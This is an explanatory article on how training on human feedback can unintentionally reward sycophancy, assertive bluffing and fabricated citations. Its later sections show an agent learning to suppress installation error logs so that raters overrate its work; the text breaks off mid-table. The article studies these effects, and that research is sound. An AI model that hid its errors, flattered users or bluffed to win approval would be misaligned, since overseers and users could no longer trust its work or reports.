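# How Training on Human Feedback Can Favour Answers That Escape Scrutiny, Without Anyone Intending It

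## What is training on human feedback, and what does it mean for an answer to deflect scrutiny?

Training on human feedback adjusts a language model so that it produces more of the answers that people rate highly. Engineers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers developed it for problems where nobody could write a good scoring rule. Most people would struggle to define a helpful answer, but they can often say which of two answers is more helpful, and the method needs only such comparisons. Early work applied it to control problems and Atari games. OpenAI used it in 2022 to make a language model follow instructions, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of that year.

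A *rater* is anyone whose judgement serves as feedback, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Raters can approve an answer without noticing that it contains a mistake. If they miss more mistakes in answers written in a certain style, training may make that style more common, although no developer wanted it. This explanation makes three claims that each need their own evidence: that raters like the style, that they miss more mistakes because of it, and that training makes it more common. Raters may like bullet points, for example, and training may produce more of them, without raters missing any more mistakes.

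### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The model being trained, called the *policy*, is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. If asked the same question a hundred times, it will give some answers often and others once or never, and training changes how often it gives each one.

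The developer first collects comparisons, in which the policy produces two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer generated in later training, so the developer fits a *reward model* to the raters' choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small addition that outputs a single number for each answer, higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.

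The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters made.

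The formula can also turn choices into scores. Suppose two answers contain the same mistake and 70% of raters pick the one that sounds more confident. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score the confident answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if 70% had picked that answer because it was true, since a comparison records only which answer the rater chose, not why.

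The last step adjusts the policy. It answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, this process can carry the policy a long way from the competent model it started as, so developers add a penalty for distance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as finding the policy that maximises

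average r(answer) − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. A larger β means more *optimisation pressure*, because it weakens the KL penalty and pushes the policy harder towards high scores. (Lambert puts β where Shapira and colleagues put 1/β, so in his notation a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.) Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but a bias in the comparisons can still reach the policy.

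A simpler way to use a reward model, called *best-of-N*, leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. N controls the strength of selection, as β does in training, and a larger N means stronger selection. Researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline alongside full training.

Human feedback is now one of several parts of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that pass an automatic check, and other models now supply many of the comparisons that people once made. But Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

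### Correctness, approval and score

An answer's correctness, a rater's judgement of its correctness and the score a reward model gives it are three different quantities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming experiment that provides a concrete example of each.

Wen and colleagues' model wrote Python programs to solve set problems. A program was *correct* if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. It had a rater's *approval* if a student with Python experience, given ten minutes, judged it correct. In a pilot study, such students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple and without awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The *score* was the reward used in training. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers imitated the students' habits by rewarding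 a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

The stand-in's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. A reward model that matches raters closely also reproduces their blind spots. For example, a program that breaks on large numbers can earn both full reward and a student's approval because neither check includes a large number.

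Bias can enter this chain at more than one point, and the raters may be biased from the start. Lambert lists several known tendencies in preference data, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting, agreement with the rater's own views, and answers that begin well.

Even if raters made no mistakes, the reward model could still be wrong, because it has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. If the better answers in the data also happened to cite more sources, the model might learn to score answers higher for citing more. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a scorer that was given only surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works existed. It ranked the output of post-trained models higher 86% of the time, and a further test with the number of citations held constant showed that it rewarded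 quantity.

Optimisation can also move the policy towards answers unlike any that raters compared, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Lambert's example is a policy that repeats rare word fragments because they happen to raise the score. A person would reject such text at a glance, so the reward model's designers will notice this failure once somebody reads the output. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised case with exact optimisation and conclude that optimisation amplifies biases in the learned reward but does not create them. Lambert's example is compatible with this conclusion, because the flaw was already in the scores and optimisation moved the policy to the answers where it mattered.

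### Two ways to miss an error

*Scrutiny-deflecting behaviour* is a feature of an answer that makes a rater less likely to find a given error. If two versions of an answer contain the same mistake and only one has the feature, raters catch the mistake less often in that version. This may happen because they check less, or because they check just as hard but the check fails.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of a failed check. People judged whether a robot was grasping an object, and the robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Even a rater paying full attention could be wrong, so the researchers addressed the problem by adding visual cues to the scene.

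Wen and colleagues found that student raters spent slightly longer on programs from the model after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, of greater variety, yet the share of programs they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic, and they found no support for the original claims in the one experiment they corrected. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training produces, but they are still a useful illustration of how people can put in slightly more effort and judge less accurately.

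A made-up reference can work through the other route. Naboulsi points out that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up, and looking it up takes considerable effort. If a rater sees the reference and therefore skips a search they would otherwise have made, the reference has deflected scrutiny. A rater who never looks anything up may also mark the answer higher for having a reference, but this doesn't deflect scrutiny, because that rater had no chance of catching the error anyway.

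In that last case the reference *merely pleases*, meaning that it raises the rating without changing whether raters detect errors. A friendly tone also merely pleases if a rater spots the mistake in a friendly answer but still ranks it above a curt answer with the same mistake. Preference data alone cannot separate pleasing from deflecting, since both appear as a higher rating. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to ask raters whether the answer contains an error, and preferably where.

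A small example shows how the distinction applies. A shop raises a price by 25% and later cuts it by 25%. A customer believes that the price is back where it began and asks a model to confirm this. The customer is wrong, because £100 becomes £125 and then £93.75. The model might give its wrong answer in any of these forms:

- **Plainly:** "The price is back where it started." A rater who does the sum finds the mistake.
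- **Confidently:** "The price is exactly back where it started. This follows directly from how percentages work." The sum is as easy as before and would expose the mistake just as surely. If the assurance leads some raters not to bother with it, the answer deflects scrutiny by reducing the checking.
- **With praise:** "Good thinking, and you're right: the price is back where it started." This is *sycophancy*, agreement or praise beyond what the facts or the user's work warrant. A paid annotator may do the sum, see the error and merely mark it less harshly, in which case the praise pleases and no more. If the rater is the customer, the praise may also take away the wish to do the sum, and then it deflects.
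- **Vaguely:** "The two changes more or less balance out, so the price ends up around its earlier level." The rater does the sum, gets £93.75, and has to decide whether that counts as "around" £100. The check was as thorough as for the plain version and produced no clear verdict.

The vague version claims less than the others, so it may not contain quite the same error. A fair experiment would need vague wording that still leaves the customer with the false belief.

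The wording alone doesn't determine which of these effects occurs. Confident wording deflects scrutiny only if it leads raters to check less, and some raters may well check an answer more if it sounds overconfident.

### The false positive rate

The standard measure of missed errors is the *false positive rate*: the share of wrong answers that raters judge to be correct. It ties approval to correctness through simple bookkeeping:

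approval = (share of answers that are right × share of those that raters approve) + (share that are wrong × false positive rate)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and raters always approve 90% of its right answers. The table compares the model before training with the model after each of three changes that training might make.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that raters approve | False positive rate | Total approval |
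|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 66% |
| Errors become harder to find | 60 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 78% |
| The model becomes more accurate | 80 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 78% |
| Only the obvious errors disappear | 80 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 84% |

When errors become harder to find, approval rises by 12 points to 78%, while correctness stays the same. Approval would also reach 78% if the model instead gave 20 more correct answers per hundred, so a developer who looked only at approval could not distinguish the two changes.

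The false positive rate can also mislead. If training corrects most or all of the 28 wrong answers that raters were already catching, the remaining errors are mainly ones that raters miss. In the last row, the rate doubles even though the model has only improved and none of the remaining errors is harder to spot than before. Wen and colleagues partly guard against this by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The mistakes on those questions can still differ in kind, and the trained model did make fewer of the common slips that their raters looked for first. Scrutiny-deflecting behaviour would raise the false positive rate, but to attribute a rise to a feature of the answers, a researcher has to compare answers that contain the same errors.

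Neither the developer nor the model has to intend any of this. Nobody has to choose the rewards, training examples or prompts in order to make the model misleading. Wen and colleagues call it "U-Sophistry", or *unintended sophistry*, when a model becomes better at convincing raters of wrong answers under such ordinary training. The policy can also shift towards answers whose errors raters miss without having any plan to mislead them. Whether this counts as deception depends on how one defines deception.

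## How can training favour such answers when nobody intends it?

Training on human feedback makes a feature more common when high-scoring answers have it more often than other answers do. This can happen because raters want the feature, because it hides mistakes, or because it tends to accompany something else that scores well. Shapira and colleagues stated this as an exact equation to explain sycophancy, but it applies to any property of an answer that one can express as a number.

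### The trained policy as a reweighted one

The training goal is to maximise average reward minus a penalty, (1/β) × KL, for moving away from the starting policy. For each prompt this problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r(answer)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Call this solution π\*. If one substitutes its formula into the training goal, any policy π turns out to achieve

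(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The second part is a loss for differing from π\*, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

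Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, exp(βr)/Z. An answer with a weight of 3 becomes three times as common. The weights average 1 over the starting policy's answers, so an answer can become more common only if others become less common.

Now let g be any behaviour, scored for each answer. It could be 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for a plain one, or it could be the number of words. The new average of g is the old average of weight × g. Subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance:

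change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers. If answers with more of g tend to have higher weights, the covariance is positive and training increases g. This is Shapira and colleagues' first theorem.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the equation takes a simpler form. If a share p of the starting answers has the feature, then

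change in share = p(1 − p) × (average weight with the feature − average weight without it)

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the policy's answers vary in whether they have the feature. It is largest when half the answers have the feature and zero when all or none do, so this idealised training cannot spread a habit that the policy never shows. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is sure of a fact, whatever the user believes, hardly ever endorses the user's mistake, so training has almost nothing to amplify. But a rare habit can still spread substantially, because the same equation means that training multiplies the *odds* of the feature by the ratio of the two average weights. A ratio of 11 takes a habit from 1% of answers to 10%.

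### A model that becomes more assertive

Suppose a model answers 40% of prompts wrongly and cannot tell which ones. It sounds assertive 20% of the time, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. Raters approve every correct answer. They approve 40% of the wrong answers that have a plain tone and 70% of the wrong answers that have an assertive one. These raters have no taste for assertiveness, and simply catch fewer mistakes when they meet it. (The percentages are invented, and whether real raters behave like this is a matter for experiment.)

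Average approval is then

plain: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

assertive: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

If approval is the reward, these two averages determine which mix of tones does best, because the model cannot distinguish its good prompts from its bad ones and must use the same mix for all of them. With β = 20, training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by exp(20 × 0.12), or about 11. This raises the odds from 0.25 to about 2.76, so the share of assertive answers rises from 20% to about 73%.

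| β | Assertive answers | Approval | False positive rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 78.4% | 46% | 60% |
| 5 | 31% | 79.8% | 49% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 81.4% | 54% | 60% |
| 20 | 73% | 84.8% | 62% | 60% |
| 40 | 97% | 87.6% | 69% | 60% |

At β = 20, approval has risen by 6.4 points, although the model has gained no knowledge. The whole increase comes from raters catching fewer of its mistakes.

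The pressure depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward, which is 2.4 here, so a β of 20 is less extreme than it may look. The KL penalty for the new mix of tones is 0.033, about half of the 0.064 gained in approval.

The result changes if something inside the model correlates with being wrong and training can tie the tone to it. On prompts that the model answers correctly, both tones earn full approval, so the share of assertive answers stays at 20%. On the others, an assertive tone earns 0.3 more approval, the odds of an assertive answer grow by a factor of exp(6), or about 400, and 99% of the wrong answers end up assertive. An observer would probably call this bluffing, but the same equation produces it.

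### Weak pressure, strong pressure and best-of-N

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in a feature's share is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The *reward gap* is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it. In the example, it is 0.12. At β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 1.9 points in assertiveness, close to the exact figure of 2.0. So under weak pressure, the sign of the reward gap determines the direction of the change.

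Under strong pressure, training may not favour the kind of answer with the higher average reward. The exponential gives so much weight to the highest-scoring answers that a few of them can outweigh a difference in averages. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. For example, suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while 99% of the answers that correct the user score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.05, and training at β = 1 still increases agreement. At β = 2, the rare high-scoring corrections raise the average weight of all corrections to about 30 times that of agreement, so training reduces sycophancy. Conversely, strong training can increase sycophancy even when agreement has the lower average, if a few flattering answers score exceptionally well. A developer who finds no bias towards a feature in the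 average rewards can therefore predict the effect of gentle training, but not necessarily that of strong training.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with ranks in place of rewards. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), and

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 16, the top answer gets a weight of 16, an answer at the 90th percentile gets 3.3, and the median answer gets 0.0005. This equation is exact for sampling, but the one for training describes an optimum that real algorithms only approach.

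Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, so a tiny bias can have as much effect as a large one. If a reward model always scores assertive answers slightly above plain ones, best-of-N will return an assertive answer whenever the policy draws one. With six draws, the share of assertive answers rises from 20% to 74%, about the same as with β = 20 in the table. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, whether it is 0.12 or 0.001.

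### The same equation in biology

Evolutionary biologists have used an equation of this form since about 1970. George Price showed that the average of a trait changes between two generations by

Cov(fitness, trait) + average of (fitness × difference between offspring and parent)

Fitness here means an individual's contribution to the next generation relative to the average, so its mean is 1, like that of the weights above. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission, which covers any change in a trait between parent and offspring not caused by selection.

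Shapira and colleagues' theorem follows if we treat each possible answer as a parent and exp(βr)/Z as its fitness. Reweighting changes how common each answer is but not its wording, so the "offspring" are identical to their "parents" and the transmission term is zero. The factor p(1 − p) corresponds to the variance in Gardner's expression for selection, which is the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. For a trait that is either present or absent, that variance is p(1 − p).

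Price's equation follows from definitions alone and by itself predicts nothing, as Gardner accepts. He reports that some critics find it empty and compare it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. The version for training can make predictions because it comes with a formula for fitness, so anyone who knows the rewards, β and the starting policy can calculate the result in advance. The resemblance also doesn't depend on the idealised optimum, since Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives gradient descent and several other learning algorithms from Price's equation.

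Neither equation contains a term for goals. Moths can become better camouflaged without any moth trying to hide, and a policy can likewise become harder to check without any plan to avoid checks. The developer's aims enter the equation only through their effect on the scores. The equation cannot rule out that a model has something like goals, but it shows that the shift would happen without them.

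### When selection for being right is stronger

The example was unfavourable to honest training in one respect. The model was either always right or always wrong on each prompt, so there were no correct answers to reinforce on the prompts it got wrong. Suppose instead that the model is right 60% of the time on *every* prompt and everything else stays the same. Training can then reinforce any of four kinds of answer to the same question.

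| Answer | Approval | Share before | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 100% | 48% | 65% | 80% |
| Right, assertive | 100% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 32% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| Wrong, assertive | 70% | 8% | 6% | 0.03% |

Correctness rises to 81% at β = 2 and to 99.97% at β = 20, while assertiveness barely changes. An assertive mistake scores higher than a plain one, but any correct answer scores higher than both. The false positive rate still rises, from 46% to 49% and then to 70%, because plain mistakes disappear faster than assertive ones. By β = 20, however, almost no mistakes remain for raters to miss.

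This good outcome requires correct answers to be common enough to select. Suppose only one answer in 10,000 is right on a hard prompt, with the same raters and β = 20. After training, 17% of the answers are right and 83% are wrong and assertive. Training has greatly improved accuracy, but it has also raised the share of assertive answers from a fifth to nearly all.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured something close to this in mathematics. Their models attempted problems repeatedly until an automatic checker accepted a solution, and human experts then examined a sample of the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% of the sampled solutions to be wrong when the checker had accepted them within two attempts, 35% after three or four attempts, and 49% after five to eight. Two language models that judged the same solutions noticed far fewer errors, at most 24% in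 the hardest group. The checker was a program, but the same arithmetic applies to a human rater. When right answers become scarce, wrong ones make up more of what the rater approves, even if the rater is no easier to fool. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a similar effect for repeated sampling in general. A model solves the easy tasks in a few attempts, false positives are more likely on the tasks that remain, and if mistakes are serious, further attempts soon do more harm than good.

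Training favours correct answers only if they also score higher than wrong ones. If raters cannot judge a subject at all, right and wrong answers in the same tone get the same reward, so training stops selecting for correctness but still selects for tone. The problem is worse if raters mark down honest caution. Suppose they approve 60% of correct but hedged answers and 70% of assertive wrong ones. At β = 20, training then multiplies the odds of the assertive wrong answer relative to the hedged correct one by about 7.

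The form of the feedback matters as well. The table took as its reward the share of *all* raters who would approve an answer, which separates a correct answer (100%) from an assertive mistake (70%). A single yes or no from one rater does not separate them, because an approved mistake looks exactly like an approved truth. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the resulting ceiling on accuracy for a system that keeps only answers that pass a check. If a share p of answers is right, and the check passes a share T of right answers and F of wrong ones, the ceiling is

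pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

With the figures from the example (p = 0.6, T = 1, F = 0.46), the ceiling is 77%, and drawing more answers will not raise it. Extra checks can lower it. In one case from the same work, 40% of answers are right and a single check passes 47% of the wrong ones, so the ceiling is 56%. But most of the wrong answers pass the check more than half the time, so a majority vote over many checks passes 60% of the wrong answers and the ceiling drops to 50%. A panel of raters with a shared blind spot would presumably lower the ceiling too.

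Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a more general result on when an imperfect reward still leads to good answers. They split the reward into true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and both are "light-tailed" (extreme values are sufficiently rare), then weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. If extreme errors are more common, a policy can earn a huge reward with almost no gain in quality by occasionally giving an answer that the reward greatly overrates. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they say that independence probably fails in practice. It does fail in the example above, where raters make no errors about correct answers and all their errors favour wrong ones.

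### How biased choices become a reward gap

Raters in the example approved or rejected single answers, but most reward models learn from comparisons, so the missed mistakes have to affect the reward through those. A rater might compare two wrong answers, one plain and one assertive, by judging each separately, picking the approved one if there is only one, and otherwise tossing a coin. If the approval rates are 40% for the plain answer and 70% for the assertive one, the rater picks the assertive answer 65% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the assertive answer's reward is then higher by log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

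Real answers differ in many ways, so Shapira and colleagues average over *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Their bias statistic, B, is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. Only mixed pairs can show whether raters favour agreement or correction, because in any other pair both answers agree or both correct.

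If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the reward gap, so a positive B means a positive gap. This is the paper's fourth theorem. Together with the result for weak pressure, it connects the raters' choices to the trained policy. If B is positive on a prompt, training with weak pressure makes the policy more sycophantic on that prompt.

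B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, because the heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins. In principle this can happen at any win rate short of 100%, but at high win rates it requires implausibly large gaps. If 95% of agreeing answers won 95% of the time, the other 5% would have to trail by more than 55 points of log-odds for B to be negative, so they would effectively never win. The exception matters when raters' preferences are mild.

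Real choices do not fit the formula perfectly. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The fifth theorem allows for such misfits:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the correction is 0.22. A bias of 0.85 then guarantees a gap of at least 0.63, but a bias of 0.1 does not guarantee a positive gap. Shapira and colleagues also construct a set of four answers with inconsistent preferences for which B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

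This argument is not specific to agreement. One could also define mixed pairs for assertive and plain answers, or for answers with and without citations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a bias that comes from the rater's state rather than from any relation between the answer and the prompt.

### What the equations leave out

The theorems assume that the reward model has infinite data and no limit on what it can represent, and that the optimisation that follows is perfect. Developers do not meet these conditions. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the usual training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, optimise approximations to the standard goal.

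How far this matters for GRPO is somewhat disputed. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest of its group. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives an exponential reweighting for a simplified version in which each reward is replaced by its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) concludes that the policies GRPO settles on combine rewards and starting probabilities differently from the standard formula. In the first analysis, the effect still has the same direction, since answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. But if tone is the only thing that affects the scores on a prompt, dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny preference for one tone count as much as a strong one.

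The equations also assume that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to others. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a tone that is rewarded on hard questions may spread to easy ones, or a habit of accuracy may spread from easy questions to hard ones. A real algorithm can also reinforce only the answers it samples. On the prompt with one correct answer in 10,000, most training runs would never sample that answer, so they could not reinforce it.

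### Tests on reward models

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, and whether the gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to quiz questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that the answer is yes. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, 64 with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

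The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of their size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The correction scored higher on most prompts, and for those the theory predicts that optimisation will make a model *less* sycophantic.

To check this, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a different model, without telling it to agree or to correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. Some agreement between the sorting and the outcome was likely, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the result was not guaranteed, because the gap came from answers another model had written on instruction, and it was a difference in averages,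 which strong selection can override.

Shapira and colleagues also compared one model before and after full training with PPO, and the trained version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts. That fits the theory, but a single pair of models is weak evidence. They also derived a penalty on agreement that would cancel the effect, but they did not test it.

No human raters took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people overlook more mistakes in answers that agree with the user. Some of the questions, including one about the model's favourite colour, have no factual answer. The scores may also reflect style. A model instructed to support the user tends to write warmly and without hedging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that favours encouraging prose would show the same gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores.

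## What happens when raters see only part of what the model did?

In the examples so far, raters could read the whole answer and still missed the mistake. When a model works as an agent, running commands or searching the web, much of what it does never reaches the rater. ChatGPT users, for instance, can rate a reply without seeing the web pages it drew on. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that if training in this situation misses the best policy, it produces one that the rater overrates more, or underrates less, than the best policy.

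### What training maximises

Call everything that happens while the agent works on a task a *run*. Each run has a true value G, which is how good the rater would judge it to be if they saw all of it. The policy sees the full state of its environment, but the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and two different runs can leave the same log. The rater therefore forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that might have produced the log, and values the log at the average under that belief:

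G_obs(run) = sum over possible runs s of B(s | log of the run) × G(s)

If a rater thinks a log is equally likely to come from a run worth 10 or a run worth 0, the rater gives both runs a value of 5.

The rater's choices between logs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs as the score. A developer who has unlimited comparisons and assumes that the rater saw everything will learn G_obs instead of G, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the policy's runs, although the developer wanted to maximise J(π), the average of G. Lang and colleagues point out that the same holds for methods that skip the reward model.

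The raters in the model are otherwise idealized. They know what they value, and their choices are noisy only in exactly the way the formula describes. Any failure in the model therefore comes from their limited view and how they interpret what they see.

### Overrating and underrating

A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse:

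E⁺(run) = max(0, G_obs(run) − G(run))

E⁻(run) = max(0, G(run) − G_obs(run))

At least one of the two is always zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + average E⁺ − average E⁻

This is the earlier bookkeeping for approval in a more general form. Wrongly approved answers count as overestimation, and wrongly rejected ones as underestimation.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best policy, π\*:

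- **Deceptive inflation:** average E⁺ is higher than under π\*, and so is J_obs. The rater overrates the work more, and the work looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** average E⁻ is lower than under π\*, and so is J. The rater underrates the work less, but the work itself is worse. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

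Their Theorem 4.5 applies when a given state always produces the same observation. If a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, and a policy π\* maximises J but not J_obs, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

The proof follows almost directly from the equation above. J_obs is higher and J is lower under π_obs than under π\*, so J_obs − J is larger. J_obs − J equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻, so either average E⁺ has risen or average E⁻ has fallen. A rise in E⁺ together with the rise in J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the fall in J is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the rater's net error must favour π_obs over π\* by at least as much as the true value lost.

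The theorem describes a policy that maximises J_obs with no KL penalty, so it applies to the limit of strong optimisation pressure. But the equation behind it holds for any policy, including a real model before and after ordinary training. It implies that if a model's work looks better after training but is no better, raters must be overrating it more or underrating it less.

Lang and colleagues construct one case in which training selects the best policy even though the rater overrates it, and another in which it selects a poor policy that the rater underrates. So neither result means that the selected policy always looks better than it is.

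### An agent that can hide its errors

In the paper's first example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics cards. The rater reads the log afterwards. The agent can skip CUDA, install it with normal logging, or install it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. But if the installation fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log looks exactly as if the agent had never attempted it.

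The driver alone is worth 1, and the driver with CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r because the rater would mind not being told. *Suspicion* is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. In the table, r = 1 and the installation has a 50% chance of success.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
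|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Normal logging has the highest true value. But a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −2, halfway between 1 for an agent that skipped CUDA and −5 for one that hid a failure. The rater values a log with an error message at −4. Training therefore favours hiding the failure, because doing so raises apparent value by 2 points, even though it lowers true value by 1. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation.

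Training switches to normal logging once a silent log looks worse than an error message, which happens when

suspicion > 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. If the rater minded concealment more, say r = 5, suspicion above 50% would be enough. The threshold doesn't depend on how likely the installation is to succeed.

If the installation has only a 10% chance of success, no level of rater suspicion leads training to the right policy. The agent should skip CUDA, which is worth 1, while normal logging is worth −2.5 and hiding errors −3.4. But hiding errors always looks better to the rater than skipping, because a failure leaves the same log as skipping and a success leaves a visible achievement. At 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks worth −0.7 and skipping −2. At 90% suspicion, normal logging looks best, which leads to overjustification, where the agent attempts an installation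 that will probably fail, since skipping it would look like a cover-up.

### A rater who distrusts silence

In the second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports errors but not successes, so a silent log can mean either that NumPy is installed or that the agent skipped it. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which shows that the installation worked but gives the rater a long log to read.

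The rewards implied by Lang and colleagues' formulas are 5 for installing NumPy quietly, 5 − r for installing it with a long log, and −1 for a failure. *Trust* here is the probability, given a silent log, that NumPy is installed. With r = 1 and a 50% chance of success, the values, leaving out the reward for Python, are:

| After installing Python, the agent | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
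|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with normal logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

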